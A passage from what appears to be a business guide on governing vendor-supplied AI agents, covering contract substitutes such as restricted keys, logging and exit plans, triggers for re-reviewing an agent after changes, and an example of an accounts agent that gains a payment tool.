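| **Incident notice** | Follow the vendor's advisories and set its own alerts for unusual payments or messages | Follow release notes and security advisories |
| **Limits on actions** | Restrict keys and require approval in the payment or mail system | Do the same, and sandbox the whole agent |
| **Notice of changes** | Compare the settings with the dated list every month | Fix the version and read the changes before installing another |
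| **Logs** | Export what the product offers and keep the records of connected systems | Switch on logging and store the logs away from the agent |
| **Audit rights** | Read existing audit reports and run a trial | Read and test the code |
| **Deletion** | Give the agent little data, and check deletion with a test record | Delete from its own stores, and check the model provider's terms |
| **Liability** | Keep the possible loss to an amount it can bear | Do the same, or buy paid support with a warranty |
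| **Exit** | Keep instructions outside the product and maintain a manual procedure | Keep a copy of the code and maintain a manual procedure |

These substitutes limit harm well but do little to compensate for it. A restricted payment key works on the day of an attack, whereas a liability clause may pay out a year later, if at all. But no setting will compensate a customer whose data has leaked. A small buyer should therefore be stricter about the data it gives an agent than about the small payments it lets the agent make.

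Some substitutes depend on skills the buyer may not have. In a study by the advisory firm ISG, which Mayer Brown cites, only 21 percent of enterprises said they had the internal skills to govern outsourced services that use AI. A company that locks an open-source framework to one version but has nobody to read the release notes may keep running a version with a known flaw.

Early cloud customers also struggled to get good contract terms. Many first moved only the work that suited the available controls, then added more critical systems as contracts and security improved. A small buyer can likewise let its agent search and draft now, and allow it to make payments only when a vendor offers better terms. The buyer should refuse the product if the terms would stop it from meeting its legal duties, for example because the vendor will not delete personal data.

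### Changes that should trigger a new review

Many companies reassess their vendors once a year. In a webcast summarised by SC Media, Joshua Marpet and Demi Ben-Ari described how a vendor can pass this assessment and then add AI functions in an ordinary update. The customer treats the update as a feature of an approved product and doesn't review it. Ben-Ari's company, Panorays, sells software for monitoring vendors, so he has an interest in more frequent checks. But the gap is real. HubSpot, for example, added web browsing and outside connections to Breeze.

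Ben-Ari recommends starting a review when something changes, such as a permission, a connection or the companies that process the data. He also argues that assessing the vendor as a whole is often too broad, because one vendor may sell several applications and add an agent to only one of them. The accounts department should therefore set review triggers for the specific agent that reads its mailbox, and record who is responsible for watching them.

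| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| **New model or model version** | Hostile content, memory and refusals of forbidden actions |
| **New tool, plugin or connection** | Credentials, reach and approval |
| **Changed default or permission** | The dated list of settings |
| **New kind of input** | Hostile content placed in that input |
| **New or longer-lasting memory** | Separation between users, and deletion |
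| **Less human review** | The largest loss before someone would notice |
| **New company receiving the data** | Data flow, retention and contract terms |
| **New purpose or group of users** | Risk tier and duties under the EU AI Act |
| **Serious flaw or incident** | Installed version, logs and exposed credentials |

Several of these changes can come from the buyer. If the marketing team starts using the accounts agent to answer customers, strangers can now write to it, even though the software is the same. Either side may also reduce human review. A managed service may replace some of its reviewers with another agent, and Mayer Brown suggests requiring the customer's approval for this if price or risk depended on the reviewers. Mondaq's *Updating The Boilerplate And Post-Signature Governance* recommends a procedure for updating the contract after major model changes, new legal requirements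 or expanded use.

How much to reassess depends on the trigger. A new read-only tool for checking exchange rates may need only a ten-minute check of its credential and network access, while a new model needs the whole set of tests with hostile content. The buyer should decide in advance which changes require pausing the agent until someone has tested them, including any change that lets it send money, delete records or contact outsiders.

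The harder problem is learning that a change has happened. Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents* advises customers to ask whether a vendor can materially alter an agent through new models, features or connections. If a vendor has never mentioned AI, Squire Patton Boggs' *What GCs Should Consider for US AI Deployment in 2026* recommends assuming that its product may contain AI unless the vendor rules it out. A buyer without a right to be told about changes can export its settings each month, list the tools from the running agent and repeat a few test requests. It should also keep the annual review, because small changes can add up even if none of them sets off a trigger.

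Suppose the clerk's agent passes its review in January, when it can only search the mailbox and draft replies. In April the vendor adds a tool that prepares payments and switches it on for every customer. The monthly comparison shows the new tool, and the person responsible turns it off the same day. The department then tests the tool's credential, approval gate and behavior with false bank details before any clerk can use it.
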